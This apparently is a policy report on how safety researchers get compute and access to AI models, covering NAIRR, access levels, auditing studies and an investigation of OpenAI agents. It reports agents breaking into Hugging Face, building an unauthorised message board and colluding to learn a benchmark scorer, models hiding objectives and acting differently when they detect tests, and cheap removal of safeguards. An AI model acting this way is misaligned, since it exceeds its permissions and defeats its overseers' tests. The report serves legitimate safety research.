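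This still leaves room for a lot of useful research. The cluster has supported work on attacks that bypassed GPT-4's safeguards, tests of whether AI systems behave ethically, and a lie detector for language models. Another supported study found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests. An attack that cheap probably didn't need free GPUs, although the research behind it will have cost more.

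### What safety researchers have received

At least seven NAIRR allocations went to safety research, broadly defined to include robustness and privacy. NAIRR posts the title and abstract of every project it supports, but its summaries group allocations by field of science, so safety projects are not listed together. In the first round, a team at NYU Tandon received an allocation for getting models that interpret images and text to follow safety rules, and a team at the University of Utah received one for testing whether compressed language models remain reliable. Antypas lists a University of Washington project on removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *Hubble* also had an allocation. *NeuronGuard* (2026), on making safety training harder to disable, credits two NAIRR awards, and *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), on how alignment training can make models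 silently depart from a task, credits one.

Seven projects is less than 1% of the more than 800 research projects that NSF says NAIRR has supported, but seven is a minimum, and the real number is almost certainly much higher. For a rough comparison, the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated from a random sample of NSF's 2018–2022 computer-science grants that 10–15% of annual AI funding supported interpretability, robustness, privacy, fairness and similar work. At that share, NAIRR would have supported 80 to 120 such projects.

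The true share could be higher, because the first call favoured safety, or lower, because NAIRR also supports scientists who only use AI. The second effect has probably grown. In May 2026, NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* featured twelve projects on topics such as farm robots, cervical cancer, space weather and nuclear energy, and none of their titles mentioned AI safety. Bruch reports that the operations center supports the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI, though NAIRR's official goals still include "AI interpretability, security and trust".

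The size of allocations matters as much as their number. The table converts A100-hours to H100-hours using Khandelwal and colleagues' timings, in which an H100 was about two and a half times as fast as an A100. The Utah team's 20,000 hours are also assumed to be A100-hours.

| Study or allocation | Approximate H100-hours |
|---|---|
| *Memory Dial*, all experiments | a few hundred |
| 100 fine-tuning runs on a 7-billion-parameter model | 890 |
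| University of Utah's NAIRR allocation | 8,100 |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch | 14,600 |
| Training two such models, one as a control | 29,200 |
| *Hubble*'s NAIRR allocation | 81,000 |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster, every chip for a year | 285,000 |

*Memory Dial* (2026), another study of memorisation, is an ordinary project. It never used more than two H100s at once, which it attributes to limited resources. The Utah allocation would have been enough for many projects of that size, or for nine sets of a hundred fine-tuning runs, but not for training one 7-billion-parameter model from scratch.

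*Hubble* shows that NAIRR can occasionally support even that. The project used 200,000 GPU hours on a cluster of 64 A100s, or about 130 days of continuous use. At the recent median price for chips of that generation, that time would cost about $320,000 to rent. An allocation of this size would be almost enough to run the two-model filtering experiment three times. The team also released its models, so other groups can study memorisation without repeating the training.

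Awards this large are hard to provide in quantity. A dozen allocations the size of *Hubble*'s would occupy the Center for AI Safety's entire cluster for more than three years. Antypas's lessons from NAIRR's first year include the possible need for consortia at the largest scales, as well as faster and more interactive access.

Two other resources meet needs that GPU-hours don't. NAIRR's partners include OpenAI and Anthropic, which Deems lists as suppliers of model services. Researchers who test agents spend most of their money on API fees, so credits for these services could help them more than access to a GPU cluster would. NSF also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared system that lets researchers examine and alter the internals of models with up to a trillion parameters. This helps interpretability groups whose own GPUs can't hold the largest open-weight models.

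### Do the programs help those who already have compute?

Critics can argue that these programs mostly serve researchers at leading universities. Allen and Taufer found that R1 universities, those with the highest level of research activity, accounted for about 71% of users of the national systems from 2014 to 2023 and roughly three-quarters of computing time. The application process may reinforce this, since a team that already has a cluster can more easily show experience and estimate how many hours it needs. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported that Stanford teams won two of NAIRR's first 35 allocations. Later that year, Stanford opened a cluster of 40 H100s for the institute's researchers, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. The professors that the Center for AI Safety lists as users also mostly work at leading universities, including Berkeley,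 Cambridge and ETH Zurich. If these groups would have done the same research anyway, free compute saves them money but adds little to knowledge about safety.

The usage figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they cover every science and stop before NAIRR began. R1 universities also do a large share of American research, so they would use much of the computing time under any reasonable system. Many of their researchers are not well supplied with computing. Allen and Taufer found that the median R1 university in states that NSF classes as receiving little research funding spent $6.1 million on computing research in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with $14.9 million for R1 universities elsewhere.

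Even a rich department may not have enough compute for the most demanding studies. *Hubble* would have occupied all 40 of Stanford's H100s for almost three months, and no department is likely to give one project its whole cluster for that long. The subsidy therefore probably helps most when it is very large, whoever receives it, or when it goes to a group with almost no resources. A well-funded group benefits least from a grant of a few hundred GPU-hours, which it could rent for about $1,000.

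*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to divide public compute fairly as an open research question. NAIRR could answer part of it by using its own records to compare projects that narrowly won an allocation with projects that narrowly missed one. If most unsuccessful applicants found other GPUs and published similar work, the allocations mainly saved money. If they dropped the experiment or ran it on a model too small to answer their question, lack of compute was the main obstacle.

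## Which safety studies need more than a public interface to a model?

Extra GPUs don't help a researcher look inside a model she can't download. If the student with the medical chatbots won a large NAIRR allocation, she could study the internals of an open-weight model, but she still couldn't find out why Claude or GPT gives in to an insistent user. The companies that own those models decide how much of them outsiders can see.

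### Levels of access

The table shows her project at each level of access, from the chat window to the training data. Each level includes the ones above it. The order is simplified from the taxonomy in Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023).

| What the researcher has | A study this permits | A study this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Typing in a few dozen conversations about one false belief | Running 10,000 conversations to get a reliable rate |
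| API | Measuring how often the model gives in | Measuring the chance of an answer too rare to turn up in an affordable sample |
| Word probabilities | Calculating the chance of that rare answer, if it is short | Testing whether further training makes the model give in more often |
| Fine-tuning | Testing the effect of further training | Finding an internal signal that the model is about to give in |
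| Activations | Training a probe to detect that signal | Permanently removing the signal from the model |
| Weights | Removing the signal and testing the altered model | Tracing the behaviour to texts the model learned from |
| Training data | Searching those texts for examples of the behaviour | Testing whether other texts would have produced a better model, which takes a new training run |

Word probabilities are useful because a language model computes much more than the text it returns. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

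p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, sets how random the choice of token is. The software draws one token, then repeats the process for the next. Suppose a chatbot recommends a lethal dose once in 10,000 replies. A researcher who sees only text needs about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the API returns the probability of each token in a reply she supplies, she can multiply them to estimate the chance of that exact wording from one request.

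Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular text, whereas its weights stay the same for every text. Black-box access covers only a model's outputs, grey-box access includes some internal signals, and white-box access includes everything inside the model.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues use these terms to define three levels of access for outside evaluators who test models before release. At level 1, evaluators can query the model for at least 20 working days. They also see its reasoning, get a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and can switch off its filters. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over how the software picks tokens. Level 3 adds the model's activations, training with the evaluator's own objective,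 and a detailed account of the training data.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 access today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. They report that some outsiders have already had access to fine-tuning and word probabilities, but that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. An academic with an ordinary API account has less than level 1 access, because she gets the model after its release and with the filters on.

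### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers and examined 66 safety papers. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in academia, said access to models could determine whether they pursued a project. One said a university lab had passed over entire projects for others that avoided the access problem. Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but found the largest open models too costly and complicated to use instead. These accounts concern specific projects, but 12 interviews are too few to show how common the problem is.

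In Bucknall and Trager's sample, interpretability and alignment papers depended more on access beyond an API than evaluation papers did. Five of the 15 evaluation papers used only an API, and interviewees thought plenty of useful evaluation remained possible that way. None of the 25 interpretability papers or 19 alignment papers relied on an API alone, and nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used open models, five used an API, and only one used a model to which its authors had inside access. The sample over-represents research done with inside access because Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five organisations outside academia, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and added papers that cited them.

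Eight interviewees also lacked basic facts about the models they studied, such as which version an API was serving or how the company had trained them. One researcher, for example, published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed the company had trained it on human feedback, and later learned from several sources that it hadn't.

Based on the interviews, Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API. It would give researchers word probabilities, fine-tuning, continued access to old versions, information about each model, and families of models that differ only in size or training. A company could offer all of this without handing over the weights.

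Interpretability researchers wanted more access, and one said that "you'd need everything". In 2023, though, lack of access to the largest models hardly held them back, because their methods were too immature to run on them. Since then, researchers have applied such methods to models with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic has used them on its own frontier models. Lack of access is therefore probably a bigger obstacle now than it was at the time of the interviews.

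### Does deeper access lead to better results?

The best-known test is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find this hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes their success to having access to the weights and training data, and reports that the team with only an API failed.

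The game shows that a competent team can miss a model's hidden objective when it has only API access. It is weak evidence about how much access helps in general, because only one team was limited to the API, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a version that they could repeat thousands of times. They gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the copies not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each copy 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. White-box tools raised its success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models where they helped most,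 and slightly reduced it on models trained more strongly not to confess. The best tool, which succeeded in 58% of runs, did not need access to the model's internals.

This result is evidence against white-box access always being better, but it doesn't show that a public API is enough. The winning tool has a second AI model write many openings, which the target continues as raw text without the usual chat formatting. Two other successful tools force the target to begin its reply with chosen words or make it write the user's side of the conversation. Companies can block all three by controlling the format of requests, so a researcher may need special permission for "black-box" methods too. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and it often failed to use good evidence. For example, when it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests,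 one tool revealed activity related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

Whether access to a model's internals helps also depends on what the model conceals. *Pando* (2026) compared prompting with white-box methods on models that explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were true, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. White-box methods helped only when they isolated the features that drove the decision. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and found that three white-box tools helped an auditor discover racial bias, but one of them made the auditor less successful at discovering age bias.

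Goyal and colleagues measured to what extent more data or computation can replace access to a model. In each experiment, they trained a probe, which is a small neural network that carries out the audit. They varied what information the probe had, how many queries it received and how large it was, and repeated every combination 64 times.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this. In the second task, which used 1,500 small classifiers, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, as the developer sometimes did. In the third, the probe was trained on 100 to 3,000 example conversations and then had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

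The table shows the effect of each resource. For the second and third tasks, the score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen manipulated answer or lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | error falls by 0.01–0.03 | error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
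| Manipulated answers | score rises by about 0.19 | helps up to about 100 queries per model | rarely helps |
| Lies | first visible layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | adds 0.17 without internals, 0.06 with them | adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 examples |

Access beyond the public interface made little difference to the fairness estimate because an auditor can calculate the gap from enough outputs. It was decisive for detecting manipulated answers. A probe given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had, because Goyal and colleagues chose substitutions that looked plausible. Access to the internals helped because they still contained traces of the wrong input.

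Lie detection fell in between. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internals, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one layer of activations, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and that layer. A company could therefore give auditors most of the benefit by exposing a single layer. But the probes learned to recognise only lies told on instruction. On other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds deeper access made the probe worse.

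These numbers are a guide to which resource matters for which audit, but they won't transfer directly to a frontier model. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters per layer of access, so the experiments don't test whether academics have enough GPUs. A dishonest developer could also falsify the activations it hands over, though that is harder than falsifying an answer.

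Companies have reasons to refuse even modest increases in access. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone. Deeper access could reveal more, and arranging it safely takes staff time. These concerns favor controlled access through a company's own servers, so that the weights stay with the company.

The case for deeper access has grown stronger as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that a deceptive model could behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, so its outputs would be poor evidence of how it acts in use. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, Apollo edited the model's written reasoning. When Apollo removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour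 rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% after such remarks were inserted.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough to tell whether it recognises a test. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned a possible test in 0.8% of cases, but measurements of its activations indicated that it recognised one in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the related activations in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

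Apollo Research evaluates models for the leading companies and would benefit from the access it recommends. The o3 experiment is still direct evidence that outputs can understate misbehaviour, in this case by almost half. The models in *AuditBench* had learned to hide their quirks from questioners, not to behave better during tests, so its results don't contradict the experiment. Apollo Research only had to read and edit o3's reasoning, which requires less than full white-box access. An academic would need access to a model's activations to look for awareness that the model never puts into words.

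### Open-weight models as substitutes

An academic who can't access the internals of a closed model can usually study an open-weight one. She can read and change its activations, fine-tune it with any objective, remove its safeguards and keep a copy indefinitely. The lie-detection experiments and *AuditBench* both depended on such models. But most developers of open-weight models don't release the training data, so researchers can trace a behaviour back to the texts behind it only in a few models made for research, such as *Hubble*.

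The best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026 on its general capabilities index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April and placed it about eight months behind. For cyber capabilities, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the institute's earlier estimate, from tests between January and September 2025, was six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap has widened or narrowed since the spring.

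A lag of a few months in open-weight models can matter a great deal. AI models' scores on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trail by about seven months on that test. Researchers can't study how a model misuses an ability it doesn't have yet. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had a similar problem in 2023, when open models struggled to keep track of which word a variable stood for. One researcher doubted that it was worth looking for the mechanism of a skill the model barely had. Studies of such new abilities now have to wait for months, but researchers can study ordinary flattery or refusal immediately.

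The models academics use are much further behind. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), Dong, Locatelli and colleagues traced the models in 74,029 language-processing papers published since 2018. The median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, as the commentator scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). At the usual precision, its weights would take up 5,600 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of seventy 80-gigabyte GPUs. The typical academic has four GPUs. Even the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared system for examining large models, supports models of only up to a trillion parameters. Access to the weights of the largest open-weight models is therefore of little use without more compute. Kimi K3 also isn't a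 full substitute for frontier models, since UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

Models with similar ability can behave differently. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. Four of the five open-weight models made similarly cautious choices and failed seriously in 4.2% to 7.7% of cases. The bolder closed models failed seriously in about 21%. A researcher who had tested only the open-weight models would have badly underestimated the danger from the bolder closed models.

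Open-weight models also differ a lot from each other. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, a probe that read only the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access to internals added more than twice as much for Mistral as for Gemma. A rate of misbehaviour measured on one model is therefore unlikely to hold for another. A method, or an explanation that predicts behaviour, is more likely to carry over, and a researcher can test whether it does. If the student finds that an open-weight chatbot gives in when users mention their own doctor, she can try the same phrasing on closed models through an API. Getting the same result would support her explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the closed model works the same way inside.

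The estimated lags compare open-weight models only with closed models that companies have released. Companies also use more advanced models internally, and academics can't run even a simple test on those. Goyal and colleagues recount that the outside researchers who examined the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also couldn't query the main model involved. Academics who have to wait for a release can't warn a company about a danger beforehand or study risks that arise while the company is using the model in its own research.

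### Retired models and blocked requests

Access to a closed model can end at any time. About 48% of the papers published since 2023 in Dong and colleagues' collection used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of all papers that used these companies' models relied on at least one version that its owner had retired or scheduled for retirement. For 34.3%, at least one version was already offline. For 1,348 papers, every model they used from these companies was offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service.

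The figures cover language processing in general, and Dong and colleagues had to estimate many of the retirement dates. Only 14% of mentions gave a model's exact version. For most of the others, they used the retirement date of the model family, and they left out names too vague to match. But the number of papers with a retired or soon-to-retire model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Dong and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models. None could be reproduced in full, partly because some model versions had been retired.

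Retiring a model rarely prevents a first study, but it stops other people from checking the result and can interrupt a study in progress. If a reviewer asks the student for one more experiment after the company has withdrawn the model, she has to repeat the whole study on a newer one or leave the question open. She also can't measure whether chatbots have become less likely to give in over the years unless somebody saved comparable results from the older models. Companies could solve much of this by keeping old versions available to researchers, as Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023. Open-weight models avoid the problem because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy.

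Filters are a more immediate obstacle in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A model may refuse a dangerous request itself, or a separate classifier may block the request or the reply. In either case, a researcher learns very little about what the model can do, because the researcher can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is blocking it.

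Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on public models can hide the models' true abilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for a reliable estimate. Companies can lift these restrictions for evaluators they trust. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of known weaknesses. There is little evidence on how many academic studies have been stopped by filters. Filters clearly obstruct tests of dangerous abilities, but not studies of the filters themselves, in which a blocked request is a result. However, a researcher who repeatedly tries to get past the filters can lose her account.

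An open-weight model may be a better subject than a closed one for studying dangerous abilities. Attackers can cheaply remove its safeguards, so a researcher who does the same and measures what the model can do is measuring a danger that no company can stop by shutting off access. A closed model's hidden abilities matter to the public mainly if someone gets past its filters or steals its weights.

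## Do researcher access programs supply what is missing?

Researcher access programs mostly give academics free use of models that anyone can already pay to use. This helps researchers who can't afford API fees, but it doesn't let them read a closed model's activations, switch off its filters or test it before release. Companies sometimes grant deeper access, but they arrange it case by case, mainly for government institutes and a few nonprofits, and they set the terms.

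### What the programs offer

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program provides API credits, while its separate ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program provides free ChatGPT accounts, according to R&D World, a trade publication. The Researcher Access Program awards up to $1,000 in credits for research on subjects such as alignment, fairness and interpretability, according to Granted AI, a grants database. The program gives priority to early-career researchers, especially those with little money. Anthropic also gives API credits to safety researchers.

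The table compares these programs with a fellowship, a public service and an investigation at OpenAI in August 2026. The dollar value of the ChatGPT accounts is an estimate based on the usual ChatGPT Plus price of $20 a month.

| Program | Who qualifies | Access | Value | Conditions on publication | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers in countries OpenAI serves | Public models through the API | Up to $1,000 for 12 months | None listed | OpenAI |
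| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, from November 2026 | Faculty and postdocs in seven scientific fields | ChatGPT Plus | Three accounts for up to a year, about $720 | None listed | OpenAI, first come, first served |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers | Public models through the API | Credits, amount varies | None announced | Anthropic |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Technical researchers free to work full-time for several months | Mostly public APIs and open-weight models | Stipend, compute and mentoring | Fellows aim to produce a public paper | Anthropic |
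| National Deep Inference Fabric | Researchers who register | Internals of open-weight models | Free use of shared GPUs | No review by the model's developer | The project, based at Northeastern University |
| METR and Redwood Research investigation | Three outside researchers | Transcripts, internal records and interviews at OpenAI | About $400,000 in API credits | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Agreed with OpenAI |

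A thousand dollars in credits is more than enough for the medical-chatbot test. It would also pay for a search for a rare behaviour in one agent in one situation, but not in a hundred, and it would cover less than 1% of the cost of the publishable agent comparison that Hugging Face priced. The credits therefore pay for cheap studies, which most groups could have afforded anyway, but cover very little of the cost of expensive ones.

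The timing of credits can matter as much as the amount. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and can take another four weeks to issue the credits. A student who just misses a deadline may wait four months, about as long as a typical project takes.

The fellowship provides mentors and a compute budget, which could help a group without an engineer more than credits would. But a professor with classes to teach can't easily leave for several months, and a fellow who works with public APIs and open-weight models can't answer questions about the internals of a closed model.

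Only the National Deep Inference Fabric gives academics routine access to the internals of large models. A researcher sends it a program that reads or changes a model's activations, and the service runs the program on its own GPUs. The service can't offer the internals of Claude or GPT, because their owners don't release the weights.

### Using a model and studying it

The largest program provides the model as a tool for other research. In July 2026, OpenAI offered free ChatGPT accounts to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers through 2027. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications in the first wave. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues, so these applications represented up to 65,000 accounts. OpenAI planned to allocate the first 10,000 accounts by lottery. If every team had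 filled its places, about 2,000 applications, or 15%, could have succeeded.

In November, OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new grants, awarded in order of application. The new grants are smaller, covering three people instead of five, and provide ChatGPT Plus. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the first-round accounts included OpenAI's most advanced models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

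The number of applications shows that academics want AI tools, but it is a poor measure of how many want to study the models themselves. When OpenAI launched the program, it suggested uses such as genomic analysis, protein modelling, literature reviews and grant applications. A biologist who analyses a genome with ChatGPT needs a correct answer, while a safety researcher needs to know how often the model gives a wrong one, what causes the errors and whether a change in training would prevent them.

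The student with the medical chatbots could use a free account to hold a few dozen conversations. The account also includes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could write the software for her experiments on an open-weight model. That would be useful if her group has no engineer. But the account doesn't replace API access, let alone deeper access, and OpenAI's description of the program mentions no exemption for researchers who deliberately provoke misbehaviour.

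She couldn't apply for the account herself either. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must be faculty members or postdocs who have published in one of seven fields in the past three years. The fields include computer science, biology and physics, but not psychology, law or political science. She would have to join as an eligible applicant's collaborator, as would a psychologist who studies how chatbots change people's decisions.

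OpenAI, on the other hand, reserves the right to study how participants use ChatGPT, combine the usage data with public data and publish the results in aggregate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that the company's economists have already analysed how more than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT in the summer pilot. Records of real use would be just as valuable to safety researchers, who could see how often users bring false medical beliefs to a chatbot and how it responds.

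### Who controls access

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found that none of the six companies whose policies they reviewed shared information about trends in use, and that the leading ones withheld their training data. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Harrington and Vermeulen studied company documents and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024, with support from the Mozilla Foundation.

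Their main conclusion was that the companies act as gatekeepers. A company that chooses which researchers get access can favour projects that match its own priorities or threaten its business less. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies involved outsiders in pre-release testing mostly where the work matched internal priorities. They also doubted that the selection processes had enough staff or were open enough to earn trust.

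This is good evidence of the power companies have, since anyone can check the terms of their programs. It is weaker evidence that companies reject good research because it might embarrass them. Showing that would require comparing accepted and rejected applications, and companies don't publish the rejected ones.

Some of this has changed since 2024. Free access now reaches far more people, and OpenAI's lottery and first-come, first-served rule give it less room to favour projects it likes, although it still decides who is eligible. Deep access remains rare. In early 2026, Charnock and colleagues still knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. The review also criticised companies for giving researchers too little stability and too little information about model versions. Dong and colleagues' count of papers that depend on retired models suggests this problem has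 grown.

The US government now also restricts access to new models. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, the restrictions reached the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested many leading models before release.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The stated aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that the request became public just after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

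The White House reversed its position within weeks. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American companies could again give the institute early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

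The institute had assessed 30 models in two years, but developers granted it access voluntarily, so it had no legal claim to Mythos 5.1. It got its access back because a minister could raise the matter with another government. A university laboratory that loses access mid-study has no comparable help. However, the dispute was short and concerned models before or around their release. It didn't affect academics who use public models through an API.

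### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had created without permission. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

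They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, communicated through the board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Nobody could have discovered this by sending questions to a public model.

The investigation improved as the investigators gained access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the investigators back twice, and for the last visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

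They also checked whether OpenAI had left much out. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other outsiders could use similar checks when a company won't let them search its systems directly.

OpenAI limited the investigators to seven agreed questions, one of which it had added. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after July 13.

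The investigators couldn't query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without the model, the investigators could reconstruct what had happened but couldn't rerun the situation with different instructions to see what would have prevented it.

They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of free API credits, 400 times the largest award from the Researcher Access Program. They warn that Sol made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could have deliberately misled them without their noticing.

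OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. One of these redactions concerns how the main model was trained and used, which researchers trying to explain the agents' behaviour would want to know.

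The report is credible on the questions it answers. The investigators accepted no payment, disclosed the terms and published findings that reflect badly on OpenAI. But OpenAI controlled the data, and METR and Redwood need its goodwill to be invited again. This dependence could make investigators more cautious even if OpenAI never asks them to change a conclusion.

The same terms would suit few academics. A doctoral student needs to follow unexpected results, which is hard if a company has to agree to each new question. A redaction could also remove details that another group needs to repeat her work. But six days of access produced a detailed account less than a month after the parties agreed on the questions. A university group with time for a short visit could learn a great deal on similar terms, though no university was formally part of this investigation.

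A company's answers to researchers' questions can sometimes be nearly as useful as access to its systems. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model and the conditions of the test. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Such a checklist takes a company little effort and reveals few secrets, so companies could complete one for academics too, though its value depends on the company answering truthfully.

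### Why companies limit access

Companies worry that outsiders will expose trade secrets or private data, help someone steal a model, or misuse a version without safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines these security risks. The study, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, governments and other organisations. Google supported the project.

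The study sorts the risks into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. It rates how severe each risk is for six types of access. The ratings come from expert judgement. They can help a company decide what to protect, but they don't show how often researchers have caused such harm. Hurel and colleagues also caution that their list of risks is incomplete.

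The risks depend heavily on the kind of access. Someone who copies the weights can run the model indefinitely, whereas a researcher using the company's servers loses access when the company closes her account. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls such as giving each evaluator only the access a test requires and setting an end date. The danger of theft is a strong reason to keep the weights on the company's machines, but with controls like these it is a weak reason to refuse a researcher one layer of activations. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiments, a single layer provided most of the benefit.

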